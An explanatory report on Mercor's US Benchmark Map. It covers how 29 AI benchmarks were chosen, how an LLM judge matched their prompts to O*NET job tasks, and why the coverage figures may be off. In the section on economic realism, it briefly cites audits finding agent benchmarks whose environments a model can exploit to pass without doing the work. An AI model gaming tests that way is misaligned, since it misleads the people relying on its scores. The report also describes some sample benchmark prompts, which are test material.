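# Mercor's US Benchmark Map: how much American work AI benchmarks test

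## What Mercor published, and the terms needed to read it

The US Benchmark Map is an online survey of how much American work AI benchmarks test. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models on equal terms. To make the map, the AI data company Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and matched their items to the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* reports that the benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks on the list. Those tasks belong to 208 of the 923 occupations, leaving 715 with no covered tasks. It also reports that about 90% of American working hours go to tasks with "little or no coverage".

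The first two results are 4.9% of tasks and 22.5% of occupations. The second is much larger because an occupation counts as covered if even one of its tasks is covered. The 208 covered occupations have an average of between four and five covered tasks each, while the average occupation on the list has about twenty tasks in total. All three results describe the supply of tests, so they would be the same whether AI models do the untested tasks well, do them badly, or cannot attempt them.

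The page lists no author or date. Mercor probably put it online in the first half of October 2026. The company's website menu had no entry for the map on 2 October, and the page was up by the 16th. Mercor calls the map a "first step" toward a resource it plans to keep updating. It calls the results provisional because the list of 29 benchmarks is an initial one. A missing benchmark might test work that now looks untested, so an incomplete list lowers the estimates of coverage, and Mercor acknowledges that it is hard to say by how much.

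Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting platform that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. It changed course because AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on the people who do this work. Mercor now hires such professionals to write training data and tests for AI developers, and told Fortune (2026) that it had 30,000 contractors in 2025. This business gives it a commercial interest in the gaps its map shows.

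### Benchmarks and prompts

The simplest benchmarks are school exams or look like them. AIME 2025 consists of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so scoring only requires checking whether the number is right.

Work tasks seldom have a whole number as their answer, so benchmarks of work need more elaborate scoring rules. OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 assignments from 44 occupations, and the model has to produce a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, an expert in the field ranks the model's work against a human professional's without knowing which is which, and the model gets a win, a tie or a loss. Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal assignments from the legal AI company Harvey, uses checklists instead. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains that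 experts write the criteria a good memo or contract must meet, and a language model checks the submitted work against each one.

A prompt is a single test item in a benchmark. Benchmark makers often call it a "task", and Mercor's page uses "task" both for the test item and for a job duty in the government's list, which makes some of its sentences easy to misread. In this report, "task" means only the job duty. The map is an attempt to connect prompts to tasks.

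A prompt can set a long task. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes four accounting prompts that Mercor simplified from its own benchmark, APEX-Accounting. In each, a model or a human accountant is partway through a company's month-end close and must search the company's working files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. The human accountants mostly needed between half an hour and three hours.

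Benchmarks with prompts of this sort are agentic, meaning the model must carry out work in several steps, usually with tools, rather than just answer a question. APEX, the AI Productivity Index, is Mercor's family of benchmarks of professional work, and it includes both kinds. In APEX-1, the model gets text from a field such as corporate law or investment banking and replies once, in text. In APEX-Agents, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, it has to complete assignments of several hours in those fields, working across office applications. Mercor chose agentic benchmarks for the map, so exam questions on contract law would not increase a lawyer's coverage, however many there were or however hard.

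It also left out saturated benchmarks, where the best models score too high to be told apart. The clearest case is AIME 2025. In November 2026 the top five models in Mercor's ranking all scored 100%, so further progress could not raise the top scores. Most cases are less clear. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the top five scored between 93.5% and 98.2%, and it is debatable whether those last few points are still informative.

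One set of prompts can be saturated while other tests of the same profession are still hard, as in accounting. Barton set out to measure how much AI helps licensed accountants with the four simplified prompts, but had to give up that question because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts with no human involved, which left no room for human-AI teams to score higher. On the full APEX-Accounting benchmark, the best model in Mercor's November ranking reached 71.5%. A map of unsaturated benchmarks can count the full benchmark but not the four simplified prompts. Work that AI does easily may therefore look untested on such a map, because every benchmark of it may be saturated.

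### Job families, occupations and tasks

The other side of the match comes from O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations. The map uses three levels of O*NET: job families, occupations and tasks. The 22 job families, such as Legal or Sales, divide into the 923 occupations. Each occupation has a list of tasks, which are short statements of what its workers do. Each list is meant to cover the whole job.

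Mercor illustrates this with Lawyers, one of seven occupations in the Legal family. O*NET lists 22 tasks for them, and Mercor prints these six (shortened here):

- prepare, draft and review legal documents, such as wills, leases and contracts
- advise clients on business transactions, liability, and whether to bring or defend a lawsuit
- interpret laws, rulings and regulations
- analyze the probable outcomes of cases from precedent
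- present evidence in court
- supervise legal assistants

Some of the six tasks would fit into a benchmark much better than others. Drafting a lease starts from written instructions and ends in a document that an expert can grade. Supervising legal assistants involves working with people over months and leaves no single product to grade. O*NET still counts each as one task. The task statements are also broad. "Interpret laws, rulings and regulations" covers questions about parking rules as well as mergers, so a handful of prompts could test only a small part of it.

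Each occupation is also broad. O*NET estimates that its classification covers more than 55,000 jobs, and someone with the title "Legal Department Manager" falls under Lawyers. The classification has 1,016 occupational titles, of which 923 have detailed data. The other 93 are military occupations and catch-all groups with names ending in "All Other". The map includes only the 923, so its totals exclude military work and the catch-all groups.

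### What a visitor sees

Below the headline totals, the page shows a tile for each of the 923 occupations, grouped by job family. Clicking a family opens it. Each tile's shading shows the share of that occupation's tasks that have matching prompts.

Visitors can adjust the map with two switches. The first sets whether a task needs one matching prompt or five to count as covered. The headline figures use five, and coverage is at least as high when the switch is set to one. The second switch selects either all 29 benchmarks, which Mercor calls the Benchmark Index, or only APEX, Mercor's own tests.

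A table gives the number of covered occupations in each family. The counts range from 29 of 36 in Computer & Math, through 5 of 7 in Legal, to 9 of 62 in Education & Library, and six of the 22 families have none. An occupation counts the same in the table whether one of its twenty tasks is covered or all twenty are. Only the shading of the tiles shows the difference, so "5 of 7" for Legal doesn't mean that benchmarks test most legal work.

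Further down, a chart relates coverage to an occupation's total pay and to a rating of how much language models could speed up the task. The full list of benchmarks and the detailed method are in separate tabs.

### From prompts to working hours

Mercor derives its three results from the benchmarks in four steps, illustrated here with an invented prompt in which a model has to mark up a draft commercial lease.

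1. **Choosing the benchmarks.** The lease prompt can count only if it belongs to one of the 29. Besides looking for agentic and unsaturated benchmarks, Mercor wanted prompts that the public can inspect (with an exception for APEX) and that resemble real work, and it limited the number of benchmarks per job family so that software would not crowd out the rest.

2. **Matching prompts to tasks.** A language model, the LLM judge, reads the prompt and tags it with every O*NET task that it takes to correspond. For the lease, "Prepare, draft, and review legal documents" is an obvious candidate, and the judge may add others. It grades nobody's answers; its job is only to pair prompts with tasks. Mercor compared its tags with those of human experts, but only on the APEX benchmarks. The procedure follows Wang and colleagues, whose project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, reports that agent benchmarks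 concentrate on programming while 92.4% of employment lies elsewhere.

3. **Counting.** If the judge has matched at least four other prompts to the same drafting task, the task counts as covered, and Lawyers then count as a covered occupation. This step yields the 924 and the 208.

4. **Weighting by time.** Tasks take up very different amounts of a working week, and some occupations employ far more people than others. Mercor therefore brings in estimates by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues of the share of working time that goes to each task. These too come from a language model; nobody timed the workers. The result is the figure of 90%.

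If "little or no coverage" means fewer than five prompts, the last step roughly doubles the covered share. The 924 covered tasks are 4.9% of the list but would account for roughly a tenth of working hours.

Earlier errors affect more of the analysis. If Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had misjudged how lawyers spend their days, the 90% would change, but the counts of tasks and occupations would not. A different threshold in the third step would change all three results, but not the matches between prompts and tasks. If the LLM judge is too generous or too strict, the error affects the count and then the hours. If Mercor left out a benchmark in the first step, the later matching, counting and weighting cannot add back the work it tests.

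## Which benchmarks were counted

All of the map's results are based on the Benchmark Index, a list of 29 benchmarks that Mercor chose from a much larger supply. It selected for public availability, agentic form, economic realism, economic diversity and balanced difficulty. The main page names only the APEX benchmarks, and the full list is in a separate tab. The other benchmarks discussed here show how the criteria work and may not be among the 29.

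Each benchmark adds matches between prompts and tasks and removes none, so all five criteria lower coverage compared with counting every existing benchmark. The size of the reduction depends on which benchmarks each criterion excludes.

### Public prompts, and the exception for APEX

To be counted, a benchmark needs at least 25 public prompts. This rules out very small public sets and benchmarks whose makers keep the prompts secret, usually to stop AI developers from training on them. GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of genomics data analysis, has ten public prompts, so it would be excluded even though the best model on Mercor's November leaderboard scored only 39%.

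A benchmark that qualifies may still have most of its prompts left out. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes at least 30 prompts for each of 44 occupations, but OpenAI released only five for each, 220 of the 1,320. A task needs five matches to count as covered. If GDPval is in the index and Mercor reads only the public prompts, all five for an occupation would have to match the same task for GDPval to cover it, unless prompts written for other occupations also matched it. GDPval would be much more likely to cover the task if Mercor could read the full set.

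Mercor makes an exception for its own benchmark, APEX. It keeps some APEX prompts secret, but it can still run them through the LLM judge and count the matches because it owns them. Another company's secret benchmark of the same professions would add nothing to the map. The APEX exception is the only selection rule that raises coverage, and it does so in professions that Mercor chose to test. The map has no setting to remove APEX from the index, so visitors can't see how much coverage the exception adds.

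The exception probably matters most for APEX-1. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all 400 of the benchmark's prompts private and publishes 100 others as examples. It is less clear whether the exception matters for APEX-Agents. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) released all 480 of the original prompts with their scoring criteria. Mercor's page for the benchmark, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, says in one place that the entire dataset is open and in another that the full set stays private.

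### What the APEX benchmarks contain

Mercor has four main APEX benchmarks. The prompt counts below come from its methodology page and the scores from its November 2026 leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Prompts | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-1 | investment banking, management consulting, corporate law, primary care medicine | 400 | 81.1% |
| APEX-Agents | investment banking, management consulting, corporate law | 240 | 84.2% |
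| APEX-Accounting | accounting | 100 | 71.5% |
| APEX-SWE | software engineering | 200 | 67.6% |

All four use rubrics, expert-written checklists like Harvey LAB's, and APEX-SWE adds automated tests of the code.

In APEX-1, the AI model receives a question and the documents it needs, and its answer is graded against a rubric with about 15 criteria on average. One published example supplies a financial model of a proposed buyout of a heating and air-conditioning wholesaler and asks what the investors would earn if they sold the business in either of two years. One criterion requires an annual return of 29.79%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. The score is the average share of criteria that the AI model meets, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

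For APEX-Agents, teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out a client project, with roles such as partner and analyst, and produced the emails, spreadsheets and slides such a project would involve. Vidgen and colleagues describe 33 of these projects, with an average of 166 files each. The model gets one instruction and has to find what it needs in the files using mail, chat, spreadsheets and other applications, without web search. To answer one short prompt, it must give a company's price-earnings ratio, which requires one number from a valuation model and another from the annual accounts. Professionals estimated that the prompts would take them 1.8 hours on average.

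The rubrics in APEX-Agents are shorter, with about four criteria each, because the experts included only what an answer needed. Vidgen and colleagues compared the grading model with human experts on 747 judgements and found that it was right 98.5% of the time. This comparison is good evidence that the scores are accurate, but it did not test whether the LLM judge in the map matches the prompts to the right tasks.

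### Agentic form

The agentic criterion rules out exams and also benchmarks in which the model only advises the user, some of which test professional work. HealthBench Professional, for example, has 525 prompts based on clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT, and the model has to write the next reply. The prompts cover advice on patient care, documentation and medical research, and the best model scores 64.5%. Such advice is a large part of what a clinician might want from a language model, but Mercor's definition excludes it. This may be one reason the counted benchmarks cover only 12 of the 89 occupations among Healthcare Practitioners.

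APEX-1 tasks also require only a single written reply, and Mercor labels the benchmark "single-turn". Mercor makes an exception for APEX under public availability but gives no reason to waive the agentic criterion too. If APEX-1 is among the 29, its 100 prompts on primary care count towards coverage, while the 525 in HealthBench Professional do not.

Whether a benchmark is agentic can also depend on who runs it. Patwardhan and colleagues call GDPval's prompts one-shot, because the model gets full instructions at the start and cannot ask questions. Mercor runs the same prompts with tools and lists the benchmark as "multi-step agentic". Mercor also converted part of CVDP, Nvidia's chip design benchmark, from a one-reply test into an agentic one. The same prompts would therefore count under a loose reading of the criterion but not under a strict one.

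### Economic realism

Prompts should resemble work that people at real companies often do, and Mercor puts economic value ahead of academic difficulty. This criterion has no numerical threshold, so it leaves the most room for judgement. It probably excludes few benchmarks beyond those the agentic criterion already excludes, since most academic tests consist of questions and answers. Realism might decide whether ProgramBench counts. Each of its 100 prompts requires an agent to rebuild a complete program, such as the database SQLite, from only the working program and its documentation. ProgramBench is public, agentic and very hard, with a top score of 20%, but few employers need anyone to do this kind of work.

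*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) similarly argues that prompts should have real business value, come from experts in the field and challenge the best models. It also describes audits that found frequent flaws in widely used agent benchmarks, including incomplete checks of the answer and test environments that a model can exploit to pass without doing the work. Mercor writes that it selected for quality, but none of its five criteria requires sound scoring. A task can therefore count as covered even if the only benchmarks that test it have flawed scoring.

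GDPval is the best-known attempt outside Mercor to combine realism with breadth. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector. An occupation counted as mostly digital if a language model labeled at least 60% of its O*NET tasks, by weight, as digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote prompts based on their own past work. The tasks would take an expert seven hours on average.

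The method leaves out manual work by design. GDPval also avoids work that depends on personal data, proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or communication between people. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and a benchmark of freelance projects, and judged the prompts in all three well defined and relatively self-contained. Even realistic benchmarks thus favor the parts of a job that can be separated from the rest and handed over with written instructions. Despite its breadth, GDPval was designed to test fewer than 5% of the 923 occupations on Mercor's map.

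### The cap on each job family

The cap is a response to programming's dominance among benchmarks, which Wang and colleagues documented. According to The Decoder, management makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark material the researchers examined, although 88% of management work is digitized.

Mercor acknowledges that the cap lowers measured coverage in software. The effect on the count of occupations is small, because benchmarks already cover 29 of the 36 Computer & Math occupations, so lifting the cap could add at most seven in that family. Lifting the cap could also add many more tasks within occupations that already count as covered.

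Mercor thinks the cap makes its estimate for the whole economy more accurate. The cap helps if it led Mercor to look for a first benchmark in another field instead of a tenth in software, which is a sensible choice when the list has only 29 benchmarks. Removing benchmarks doesn't by itself make the estimate more accurate, because it only lowers coverage further.

Some benchmark makers reject breadth as a goal. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say it is a mistake to base a general benchmark on GDP shares or O*NET, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. Their benchmark covers eleven areas, including chip design, finance and law, and they deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. This approach is a reasonable way to follow the most advanced models, but if other benchmark makers adopt it, new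 tests will keep covering work that is already tested, leaving the same gaps in coverage of American work.

### Saturation is a moving line

Balanced difficulty means the best models have not yet saturated the benchmark. Mercor's main page gives no score that counts as saturation, and scores are rising quickly. The top score on APEX-Agents rose from 75.5% in late September 2026, by Claude Sonnet 5.5, to 84.2% by late November, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Mercor published the map between those dates.

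The rise since January is even larger, but harder to measure. Vidgen and colleagues reported that the best model at launch met every criterion on 24.0% of the prompts. Mercor has since halved the number of prompts and now ranks models by the average share of criteria they meet. The January leader scored 39.5% on that measure, so 39.5% is the fairer figure to compare with current scores.

Coverage on the map can fall because AI has improved, which will make later versions hard to compare with this one. If Mercor declared APEX-Agents saturated at 90% and took it off the list, any task that needed its prompts to reach five matches would change from covered to uncovered. The prompts and results would still exist, and everyone would know as much as before about how well AI does that work. APEX-1 might make up for some of the loss because it tests the same three professions, but at 81.1% it is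 also close to 90%.

Indexes sometimes drop benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 as "legacy" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The top score on this test of command-line work is 87.3% in Mercor's ranking. Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which the best model scores 59.6%, has replaced it in the firm's main index. A successor like this keeps its field on Mercor's map. Software benchmarks get successors quickly, but a field with only one benchmark may not get any.

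Saturation can also come from the scoring rule. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs of eight agent benchmarks and traced much of their saturation to pass/fail grading. In ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the top ten systems have different contest scores but tie when graded only on whether they beat the median human. Hu proposes keeping the same prompts and grading how good each result is. GDPval allows a similar change, since its makers can compare a model's work with a stronger model's instead of a human's. Dropping a benchmark from the map may therefore discard prompts that could still distinguish between models.

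Mercor accepts that its rule may understate coverage of work that language models can do easily, but says that counting saturated benchmarks would risk overstating it. For example, five simple prompts about parking fines could get "Interpret laws, rulings and regulations" marked as covered, and the label would remain after models had mastered that small part of the task. Mercor could avoid choosing between these errors by adding a third setting to the map's switch that includes saturated benchmarks. Visitors could then see which work has been tested at some point and which still has a useful test.

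### How much an incomplete list could hide

The 29 benchmarks are only a first selection from those that meet all five criteria. The threshold of five matching prompts adds to the downward bias that Mercor acknowledges, because a task with four counts the same in the headline figures as a task with none. Adding a single benchmark could bring many such tasks up to the threshold.

Leaving out one broad benchmark could reduce the map's coverage more than leaving out dozens of narrow ones, so which benchmarks are missing probably matters more than how many. According to heise online's *AI agents developed past the job market*, Wang and colleagues examined 43 benchmarks, which together covered 56.5% of the work fields in their classification. GDPval alone covered 47.8%, and the other 42 added less than nine percentage points. These percentages are far above Mercor's 4.9% because Wang and colleagues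 counted fields of work, while Mercor counts single tasks with at least five prompts.

A rival map from BenchmarkList, a website that catalogs AI benchmarks, gives a rough idea of how a much longer list would change Mercor's map. It sorts work into 66 job categories and counts 528 benchmarks for software engineering alone. It puts coverage at 100% for software engineers, finance professionals, corporate and legal professionals, and customer service representatives. These figures come second-hand from sowebsites.co.za, a South African business site, and BenchmarkList may well count work as covered more loosely than Mercor does. Its figures for manual and service work are still low: 21% for the building trades, 17% for cashiers, and no benchmarks for postal workers. If the figures are even roughly right, a longer list would fill in much of the office work on Mercor's map and leave most of the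 manual work blank.

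## How prompts are matched to job tasks

Mercor uses the LLM judge to identify which of the 18,797 tasks each prompt in the 29 chosen benchmarks tests. The judge can tag a prompt with any number of matching tasks, so one prompt about a company's taxes could count towards tasks of accountants, tax preparers and financial managers. Matching them by hand would be impractical, since even 1,000 prompts would make almost 19 million prompt-task pairs.

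Mercor's main page does not define what it means for a prompt to "correspond" to a task. It could mean only that the prompt resembles something in the task statement, or it could mean that doing well on the prompt is evidence that the model can do the task. For example, a prompt that asks the model to correct a paralegal's memo resembles part of "Supervise legal assistants", but a model that corrects memos well may still be bad at supervising people.

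### The study behind the method

Mercor took the procedure from *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), a paper by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 prompts. Each benchmark had to let the model act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and include at least some prompts that corresponded to real work. These conditions are looser than Mercor's, so the collection includes benchmarks of online shopping and travel planning.

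GPT-5 then tagged the prompts with entries from two lists. The first is a tree of work domains that branches from job families to occupations to tasks. It contains 5,806 tasks that involve computer use, less than a third of the number on Mercor's map. The second, which Mercor does not use, is a list of skills such as "Getting Information". The researchers wrote out the tree as a list of complete paths, such as the one from Business and Financial Operations through Accountants to preparing adjusting journal entries. GPT-5 received this list with each prompt's instructions and had to name every path that the prompt covered.

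Some of the benchmarks are very large and repetitive, so the researchers sampled them. They added prompts in batches of five until new batches added little coverage, for a total of 10,288 prompts, about 14% of all prompts. To check this stopping rule, they reshuffled each benchmark's sample 500 times and reapplied the rule each time. TravelPlanner needed an average of 8 of its 300 sampled prompts, while GDPval needed all 220. Because the check used only sampled prompts, it could not detect rare kinds of work among the prompts left out.

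Sampling suited Wang and colleagues because they asked whether benchmarks reach a field of work at all. It would distort Mercor's count, because a task needs five matching prompts to be counted and a sample might include only two of them. Mercor says its judge tags each prompt, so it presumably dropped the sampling step.

### How often the tags were right

GPT-5 placed 91.2% of the prompts in a work domain and 95.5% under a skill. It named no path for most of the rest and an invalid path for 0.8%. These percentages measure only how often GPT-5 gave a usable answer. The researchers needed human annotators to find out whether the answers were right.

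Their paper describes this human check in two ways. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 prompts, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 prompts from each benchmark, which would make almost 850 in total, and agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of domains and 93% of skills. The paper does not say whether these were separate checks. The results are similar, but the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way for the smaller sample and about two for the larger one.

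In both versions, the annotators graded GPT-5's answers, marking each set of paths as all correct, all wrong, missing something or containing extras. People who see a plausible answer first may accept it too easily. It is also much easier to notice a wrong path on a short list than to think of a missing one among 5,806 tasks, so the check probably caught more wrong paths than missing ones.

In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, reports a blind check on a similar problem. Stein sorted 177,436 software tools that AI agents can use, such as tools for sending email, by the O*NET task they help with. The full list of 18,796 tasks was too long for a model to read at once, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose one of 12 broad categories, then one of about 33 clusters within it, and finally one of about 47 tasks. If the model chose the wrong category, it could no longer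 choose the right task.

Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning then assigned tools, or bundles of tools, to the 12 categories without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 74% of the tools and 78% of the bundles. They agreed only partly with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57 for tools and 0.32 for bundles, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

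Stein found the assignments less reliable at levels more detailed than the 12 categories, where GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed less than 70% of the time. Stein therefore focused on the broad categories and on occupations. Mercor counts individual tasks, the level at which Stein trusted the assignments least.

Mercor's judge may well do better than these figures suggest. Stein's model could pick only one task for each tool, so two different but reasonable choices counted as a disagreement. Mercor's judge can list both. Tool descriptions also tend to be shorter and vaguer than work assignments. Still, the 90% agreement Wang and colleagues found would probably be lower if annotators had to choose exact tasks without seeing the model's answers.

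### Mercor's check on APEX

Mercor compared the judge's tags with human experts' tags on APEX. This could be a stricter check than the one by Wang and colleagues if the experts chose their tags before seeing the judge's. The main page gives no agreement rate and refers readers to the methodology tab for details of the expert review.

The judge probably does best on APEX, so even a very high rate there might not carry over to the other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that people and GPT-5 disagreed mainly on ColBench and GAIA, probably because those prompts are less connected to real work. By contrast, professionals wrote the APEX prompts about their own fields, and it is usually clear whose work each prompt describes.

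APEX also has no benchmark for Community Service, a family that includes social workers and counselors, yet the map shows 10 of its 14 occupations as covered. Most of these matches probably come from prompts that the experts never checked. They may be correct, but a high agreement rate for prompts about company buyouts is weak evidence of that.

### Prompts that fit several tasks

Some prompts have no single right match. Wang and colleagues give the example of "build a music recommendation system", which could be media work because of its subject or computing work because someone has to program it. People and GPT-5 sometimes matched such prompts differently. In the study, 77.1% of prompts mapped to more than one work domain.

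Mercor's judge can tag both fields instead of choosing one. The computing tag would change little, because benchmarks already cover most computing occupations. The media tag could matter more, because a media task might count as covered after five such prompts, even though all five test programming.

A prompt that asks for a draft contract raises a different problem, because several occupations do similar work. Lawyers draft documents, paralegals draft them for a lawyer to approve, and legal secretaries prepare them from templates and notes. If the prompt asks for an unusual clause that protects a buyer from a lawsuit, Lawyers is the obvious match. If it supplies a standard lease and a client's details, any of the three could do the work.

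Suppose the 29 benchmarks contain 40 prompts of this second kind. A judge that tags only the lawyers' task adds one covered task. A judge that also tags similar tasks of paralegals and legal secretaries adds three covered tasks in three occupations. These occupations span two job families, because legal secretaries belong to Office & Admin. Both judges tag the same prompts, which provide the same information about AI models.

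This makes one of Mercor's examples harder to interpret. Mercor reports that the benchmarks heavily cover lawyers' tasks but barely cover those of legal secretaries. Benchmark makers may have ignored secretarial work, but the judge may also have contributed to the gap by classifying any prompt set in a law firm as lawyers' work. Mercor could test this by removing job titles from a sample of prompts and running the judge again.

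A judge may also miss work that the prompt does not mention. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmark prompts often state the goal without the activities needed to reach it. For example, a judge given only the short price-earnings prompt from APEX-Agents might tag a valuation task and overlook the work with the annual accounts.

### Why small rates of false matches matter

The judge checks each prompt against 18,797 tasks, so even a small error rate can produce many false matches. If it wrongly matched 0.1% of the tasks, each prompt would get about 19 false tags.

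The table shows how such errors could affect the map. It assumes 5,000 prompts, an invented number, and false matches spread at random across all tasks. The last column counts the tasks that would reach the threshold of five through errors alone.

| Rate of false matches | False tags per prompt | Average false tags per task | Tasks covered by error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 3 |
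| 0.04% | 7.5 | 2 | about 990 |
| 0.1% | 18.8 | 5 | about 10,500 |

If the judge wrongly accepts 0.01% of the tasks that don't fit a prompt, the threshold removes almost all the effect of these errors. If it wrongly accepts 0.04%, errors alone would produce more covered tasks than the 924 that Mercor reports.

Random errors are unlikely to have caused this. Random false matches would scatter covered tasks across the whole economy, but in Mercor's results, six of the 22 job families have no covered occupations. The judge also seems unlikely to add seven or eight wrong tasks to a typical prompt.

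False matches that cluster are a more serious risk. A judge is much more likely to confuse a contract prompt with a similar task in another occupation than with an unrelated one, such as repairing a roof, and it may repeat the mistake on similar prompts. Suppose it wrongly tags the same secretarial task for five of 50 contract prompts. Those five matches are enough for the task to count as covered, but the error rate across all pairs of the 50 prompts with the 18,797 tasks would be only about 0.0005%. The threshold of five therefore gives little protection against clustered errors, and an overall accuracy figure would hardly show them.

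### Missed matches near the threshold

Missed matches lower coverage, especially for tasks with barely enough matching prompts. Suppose the judge finds each correct match 90% of the time and its misses are independent. If a task has exactly five matching prompts, the judge has to find all five for the task to count as covered. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the task has a 41% chance of wrongly counting as uncovered. That chance falls to 11% with six matching prompts and to about 0.01% with ten.

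A task with four correct matches has the opposite problem, because one false match makes it count as covered. A task two prompts above or below the threshold is safer from a single error. The map's accuracy therefore depends partly on how many tasks have close to five matches. Stein's results suggest that small numbers of matches are common in this kind of exercise, since only 766 of the 2,060 tasks with at least one matching tool had ten or more.

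The calculation is too optimistic if the judge's misses cluster in the same way as its false matches. If the judge never matches contract prompts to legal secretaries, it will miss all 40, and the secretaries' task will look untested even though it has eight times as many prompts as it needs. Mercor could check for both problems by asking experts to review tasks with four to six matches and tasks that have no matches but closely resemble covered ones.

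## How coverage is counted

Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered. Mercor's table of job families also shows which families have any covered occupations.

| Level | Covered | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 924 | 18,797 | 4.9% |
| Occupations | 208 | 923 | 22.5% |
| Job families | 16 | 22 | 73% |

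The shares rise from one level to the next because a group counts as covered if any one of its members is covered. If the whole economy were treated as one group, the same rule would give a share of 100%.

### One covered task is enough

For example, an occupation might have 20 tasks and 24 matching prompts. One task has twelve prompts, two have four each, one has three, one has a single prompt, and the other 15 have none. Only the task with twelve prompts reaches the threshold, so 5% of the occupation's tasks are covered, but the occupation still counts as covered.

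Another hypothetical occupation has 20 tasks with four prompts each. It counts as uncovered because none of its tasks has five prompts, even though its 80 prompts are more than three times as many and reach every part of the job. Real benchmarks are unlikely to spread their prompts so evenly, but an occupation has a better chance of counting as covered if its prompts are concentrated on one task.

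The covered occupations have an average of 4.4 covered tasks each, which is about 22% of their tasks if their task lists are of average length. The benchmarks cover a little over a fifth of the occupations, and multiplying the two shares gives the overall task coverage of 4.9%.

The covered task may also be a minor part of the job. O*NET's *Task Statements* file labels each task as core or supplemental. A task is core if at least 67% of the people surveyed call it relevant to the occupation and its average importance rating is at least 3. All other tasks are supplemental, and the 18,797 tasks include both kinds. An occupation could count as covered because of a task that more than a third of its workers consider irrelevant to their job. Mercor could prevent this by requiring at least one core task to be covered.

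A stricter rule would require a minimum share of tasks, and the result would depend on the minimum chosen. The Stanford SALT Lab, a research group that studies AI agents and work, cites estimates that language models may affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, but over half of the tasks of only 19%. It also cites data from early 2025 showing that in 36% of occupations, people already used AI for at least 25% of the tasks.

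If Mercor required at least 25% of an occupation's tasks to be covered, an occupation with 20 tasks would need five. The current average is 4.4 covered tasks, and a few heavily tested occupations probably raise it, so more than half of the 208 occupations might no longer count. Mercor already calculates each occupation's share, so it could easily check this.

### Why five prompts and not one

Mercor's main page gives no reason for choosing five. The best argument for a threshold above one is that the LLM judge makes mistakes. The earlier example has 5,000 prompts and a judge that wrongly accepts 0.01% of the tasks that don't fit a prompt. If the errors are random, each task gets an average of 0.5 false matches. The table shows how many tasks would count as covered because of these errors alone.

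| Prompts required | Tasks covered by error alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 7,400 |
| 2 | about 1,700 |
| 3 | about 270 |
| 4 | 33 |
| 5 | 3 |

With a threshold of one, even this very accurate judge would wrongly mark 39% of the list as covered. A threshold of four would remove nearly all of the random errors, so five is a cautious choice but not the only sensible one. Thresholds this low would not remove errors that cluster on similar tasks.

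Five prompts also give more information about a model than one. A model that succeeds on half of all prompts of some kind has a 50% chance of passing one, but only a 3% chance of passing five in a row. But a model with a true success rate of 55% would pass all five about 5% of the time, so a perfect score can't rule out a rate that low with much confidence. A model would have to pass 29 prompts in a row to show with the same confidence that its rate is above 90%. Five prompts are enough to show that some test of the task exists, but too few for an employer to judge whether a model does it reliably.

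These calculations assume the prompts are independent samples of the task, but they may not be. Mercor's rule doesn't require the five prompts to come from different benchmarks, or even from different projects. The original version of APEX-Agents had 480 prompts for 33 client projects, or about 15 per project. So five questions about one fictional company's accounts could be enough to cover a task that accountants do for every sort of business. Requiring matches from at least two benchmarks would be a simple safeguard, though it would lower coverage in fields that have only one.

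Visitors can see the effect of the threshold by switching the map from five prompts to one. Stein's counts for software tools suggest that the effect could be large. Some of the tasks covered at one prompt but not at five need only a few more prompts, while others have no real test and were counted only because the judge made a mistake.

### Why another study reports 56.5%

The 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied cover 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills. Both percentages are far above Mercor's 4.9% because domains and skills are much larger units than the single tasks Mercor counts.

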